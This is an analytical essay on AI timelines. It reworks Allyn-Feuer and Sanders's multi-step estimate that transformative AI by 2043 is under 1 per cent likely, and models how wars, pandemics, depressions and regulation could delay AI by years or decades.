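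Such limits are also poorly targeted for safety, because they restrict a hospital's use of AI as much as an AI lab's experiments. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* warns that a backlash could lead to broad bans of this kind if governments don't prepare a better alternative.

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise grow 1.7-fold a year. If local limits blocked a tenth of each year's additions, the stock would be about five months behind that path after five years. If they blocked half, it would be a little over two years behind. Blocking half would require limits in most of the places where companies want to build.

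## Whether a shock adds years or decades

A crash, a war or a political decision could interrupt AI development. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders tried to combine the risk of such shocks with the technical obstacles in one calculation, and concluded that transformative AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. Shocks lower that figure less than technical obstacles do. The calculation covers only whether a shock makes AI miss 2043, so a three-year delay can count as much as a thirty-year one.

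### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave estimates of about 10 to 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes for forecasting technology. They chose one of the most demanding milestones, which requires AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour and to be in use on a large scale.

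They listed ten things that must all go right, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
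| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause one, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The probabilities of the five technical and production steps multiply to 1.1 per cent, and the chances of escaping the five kinds of shock multiply to 38 per cent. Together they correctly give the forecast of 0.4 per cent. Assuming that nothing could interrupt AI would raise the forecast only to 1.1 per cent, while assuming that all five steps were certain to succeed would raise it to 38 per cent.

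The estimates for shocks are rough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40 per cent and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 75 per cent, which makes the chance of a delay from war 30 per cent. They counted the Great Depression as the only slump in about 200 years that clearly slowed technology, and inferred a 10 per cent chance of another in 20 years. They assumed that half of such slumps would make AI miss the deadline. Inventors still produced a great deal in the 1930s, but American patent applications fell by more than 40 per cent that decade and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

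They also tried a deadline of 2100, and their estimate rose to 41 per cent. Even a delay of several decades would usually leave enough time before then, so a shock would matter only if people lost the ability to build AI, or their interest in it, for most of the century. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding each such shock multiply to 72 per cent. For war, pandemics and depression alone the figure is 84 per cent, which leaves a 16 per cent chance of a very long derailment. These estimates are the part of their work most relevant to a delay of decades, but they gave little evidence for them. They offered the 2100 figures mainly to show that their method can produce a high answer.

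### Objections to the method

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce a small number. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each give 35 per cent overall. If a forecaster split each step in two and still gave every part 90 per cent, the answer would fall to 12 per cent, though nothing about the world had changed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss a famous failure of this kind. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at 50 per cent each. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than Silver first thought, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50 per cent.

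They replied that they had allowed for this. Their 46 per cent for chips and power assumes a world already on course for transformative AI, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise. Critics doubted that they had allowed for it enough. In a world with enough factories to supply such an AI, Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the chips, so a war there would do less damage.

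A single breakthrough could also satisfy several steps. If AI took over AI research, it might find better algorithms and ways to learn faster and run more cheaply. In the extreme case, the five technical steps are so closely linked that achieving the hardest means achieving all of them. The chance of achieving all five is then 16 per cent and the full forecast is 6 per cent, fifteen times the original but still below the lowest of the judges' estimates. Linking the steps therefore gives a high forecast only if the 16 per cent for running costs is also too low.

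Another critic pointed out that the list includes five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. An international race, a surge of investment or a scientific breakthrough by an early, expensive AGI might each bring the date forward. If each had a 5 per cent chance of getting AI there by 2043, the forecast would rise from 0.4 per cent to about 14 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would rise to about 3 per cent. The larger estimate is generous, because more money and urgency might not be enough if researchers still lacked the right algorithms. But the original forecast is so low that even small chances of an omitted route would raise it several times over.

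Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would speed up its own development only gradually. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1 per cent a year in the 1700s. Chip-design software didn't produce a sudden jump in chips either. They added that millions of clever people don't work on AI because nobody pays them to, so a shortage of intelligence wasn't holding research back. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled is evidence against this view, to the extent that AI caused the change.

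### Which technical steps look different in 2026

Running costs have changed most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times the figure Erdil used. They started from that estimate but allowed for AI needing far more or far less computation than the brain. A single H100, which currently rents for $2 an hour, can match Erdil's figure. Matching the lower end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range would take 100,000 H100s and cost $200,000 an hour.

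Today's agents use far less computing power than either. Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could run implies about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second for each, some 50 million times less than the lower brain figure. The estimate covers only work AI can already do, and the remaining work may need much more computing power. Even so, a 16 per cent chance of costs below $25 an hour by 2043 now looks much too low.

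The same uncertainty affects chip production. If each digital worker needs less computing power, the world needs fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought making the chips would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that factories cut into chips) and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Chip production has also grown quickly since they wrote.

AI seems to learn more slowly when it needs data from the real world. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, played 44 million games in nine hours because a computer can simulate a game quickly and see at once who won, whereas a self-driving car has to learn from real traffic. Sanders told a critic that the slow part is the repeated cycle of deploying a system, collecting data, training on it and deploying again, and that a single training run is only one stage of this cycle.

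Self-driving cars have since done better than the 2023 paper might suggest. It cited the closure of several projects and expressed doubt that AI drivers would match people on cost and quality by 2043. By April 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in American cities. But Waymo's work began at Google in 2009, so it took about sixteen years to get this far on one job, and the service still covers only a small part of the world's roads.

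80,000 Hours lists the gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure it by having AI run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, including the staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Feedback on this kind of work comes slowly, and an AI can't repeat a difficult week with the same employees thousands of times.

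Robots matter only for the milestones that include physical work. Leaving them out would raise the original forecast to just 0.7 per cent. If a reader instead gives algorithms, running costs and chip production 80 per cent each and keeps the other estimates, the technical steps multiply to 12 per cent and the full forecast becomes 4.6 per cent. Learning is then the least likely step, and shocks account for a larger part of the remaining doubt.

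### How much a pandemic could do

The 90 per cent chance of escaping a pandemic combines two estimates of 95 per cent, one for natural diseases and one for engineered ones. For natural diseases, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely on a study which found that extreme epidemics became three times as frequent between the 1600s and the 1900s. The study projects that the yearly risk will triple again in the coming decades. That implies about a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, or 18 per cent over 20 years.

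Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also quote a far lower forecast. A group of about 30 superforecasters and specialists gave a 3 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least 1 per cent of humanity by 2050. Spread over 28 years, that is about a ninth of the yearly risk in the study, even though 1 per cent is roughly the toll Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for the 1918 pandemic.

They also misstate the chance of a COVID-like pandemic within 20 years as 66.8 per cent. At their yearly risk of about 2 per cent, the chance is 33.2 per cent, and 66.8 per cent is the chance of avoiding one. The error doesn't affect the final forecast, which depends on more severe pandemics.

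The same group of forecasters put the chance of an engineered pandemic on that scale at 3 per cent by 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of one that delays transformative AI past 2043 at 5 per cent, because they expected better AI and biotechnology to make such an attack easier. They also expected AI to help with vaccines and other defences, so it could raise or lower the overall risk.

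The COVID-19 pandemic caused shortages but did not slow AI in any obvious way. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, and carmakers were short of chips for years. Yet worldwide chip sales rose by more than 6 per cent in 2020 and by 26 per cent in 2021, as people working from home bought computers and cloud companies expanded. OpenAI released GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in the first summer of the pandemic.

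A disease that killed 1 per cent of people at random would kill about 1 per cent of AI researchers and chip engineers, so the deaths alone wouldn't delay AI by much. Closed borders, absent workers and frightened investors could delay it more, but the factories would still be standing when the disease passed. To delay AI by decades, a pandemic would have to kill a large share of the people who know how to make chips, or break up world trade for a very long time. An engineered disease might do that, though the forecasts above concern much less extreme events.

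### Exposure over time

Shocks need time to happen. If the chance of escaping all five kinds is 38 per cent over 20 years and the risk is the same every year, the chance of escaping them over t years is

0.38^(t ÷ 20)

This gives 86 per cent for three years. The table starts in January 2027, and its earliest date is Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project published in April.

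| Date of the milestone | Years of exposure | Chance of escaping all five |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 1.5 | 93% |
| January 2030 | 3 | 86% |
| January 2032 | 5 | 78% |
| January 2037 | 10 | 61% |
| January 2043 | 16 | 46% |
| January 2050 | 23 | 33% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this point. If transformative AI came by 2043, they expected it to come near the end of the period. They advised anyone who expects it within five or ten years to cut their estimates for shocks substantially.

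The yearly risk may be higher than average in the near term, however. Warnings about Taiwan centre on 2027, AI shares fell sharply in November, and the leaders of two AI companies are asking for limits on their own technology. If the risk over the next three years were three times the average, the chance of avoiding an interruption in that period would fall from 86 to 64 per cent.

The table also treats every shock as if it had to be large enough to make AI miss a date 20 years away. A much smaller shock, such as a credit squeeze that holds up data centres for a year, can make a forecast for 2030 fail. So the table probably understates the chance that something makes AI miss a near date. It also doesn't show how long the delay would be.

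### A model of the delay

A simple model, with illustrative numbers rather than forecasts, shows why the length of the delay varies so much. Suppose AI will reach the goal in five years if, each year, training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so the goal requires about 760,000 (15⁵) times today's amount.

A war or crash now stops compute growing for three years. Researchers keep improving their methods, but with few new chips for experiments they manage only 1.5-fold a year. Growth compounds, so the way to compare the two rates is by their logarithms:

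log 1.5 ÷ log 15 = 0.15

During the halt, AI progresses at 15% of its normal rate, so three years bring only 0.45 years' worth of normal progress. If growth then returns to its old rate, AI reaches the goal about two and a half years late.

A lasting slowdown works differently. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year from now on, the wait is

5 × log 15 ÷ log g

Suppose compute growth falls permanently to 1.3-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide if spending on them stayed flat. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, g is 3.9 and the wait is 10 years. If algorithmic progress also falls permanently, to 1.5-fold a year, g is 1.95 and the wait is 20 years.

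The next table repeats the calculation for goals that are nearer and further away.

| Wait without a shock | Three-year halt | Compute slows for good | Both slow for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.5 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 5 years | 7.5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10 years | 12.5 years | 20 years | 41 years |

A temporary halt adds the same two and a half years however far away the goal is. A lasting slowdown multiplies the remaining wait, so it adds more time the further away the goal is when the slowdown begins. If both inputs slowed permanently after four of the five years had passed, the last year's progress would take about four years, and the total delay would be about three years.

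A temporary shock would have to last extremely long to delay transformative AI by decades. A 20-year delay would require compute to stop growing for more than 23 years while algorithms improved slowly. The ten-year depression that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine after an engineered pandemic would cause a delay of about eight and a half years if it stopped compute growth completely.

### What the model leaves out

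The largest omission is AI speeding up its own research. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold. Even if compute growth had permanently fallen to 1.3-fold a year, the wait would be five and a half years instead of 10. Without the slowdown, it would be about three and a half years, so the shock would add two years instead of five. These figures assume that AI could keep up that pace without many new chips, which Erdil doubts.

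The model also has compute growing fivefold a year if there is no shock, but the leading labs probably can't maintain that rate beyond 2027. If it lasted two more years and then fell to 1.7-fold a year, with algorithmic progress unaffected, the wait would be seven years instead of five, even without a shock. Anyone who measured a shock's delay against the old trend would wrongly attribute those two extra years to the shock.

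Some of the model's omissions make its estimated delay too short. It leaves out the loss of existing chips and knowledge, though bombing could destroy both, and rebuilding after a major war could take years before growth resumed. It also counts only the computing power needed to develop the AI. Transformative AI also requires enough chips to run it across the economy, robots, and firms that have learned to use it. A shock that closed factories could delay all of these even after the AI had been developed.

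Others make it too long. Companies might catch up after a halt by spending faster than before, particularly if governments helped. Some events that slow AI in one country could also lead another to spend more on it.

### What it takes to lose decades

In the model, the wait reaches 20 years only if spending on chips stops growing and research slows to little more than a third of its normal pace, and both changes last. A crash could stop the growth in spending if investors never returned. A lasting treaty that also restricted research could cause both changes, and so could a war that ruined the countries able to rebuild.

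Several shocks together could also produce a long delay, and they are more likely to coincide than separate estimates suggest. Suppose the chance of a war that derails AI is 30 per cent and the chance of such a depression is 5 per cent. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1.5 per cent. If every depression came with a war, the chance of both would be 5 per cent, and the chance of neither would rise from 66.5 to 70 per cent. Links between shocks therefore raise the chance of avoiding them all as well as the chance of suffering several. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a depression. In the model, a three-year halt followed by permanently slow compute growth lengthens a five-year wait to 12 years, even if algorithmic progress returns to its normal pace after the halt.

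The goal may also be much further away than the forecaster believes. If transformative AI needed 20 years of progress at the old rate, a three-year halt would extend the wait to 22 and a half years, nearly all of it due to the difficulty of the problem. A lasting fall in compute growth would by itself add another 20 years.

Shocks therefore matter most to people who expect a long wait. On the even-risk calculation, someone who expects transformative AI in three years faces a 14 per cent chance of a shock before then. If every such shock delayed progress by two and a half years, the average date would move by about four months. If one in ten caused a 15-year delay instead, it would move by about six months. Someone who expects to wait 20 years faces a 62 per cent chance of at least one shock, and a permanent slowdown would add more to their wait because far more progress would remain to be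 made at the slower pace.
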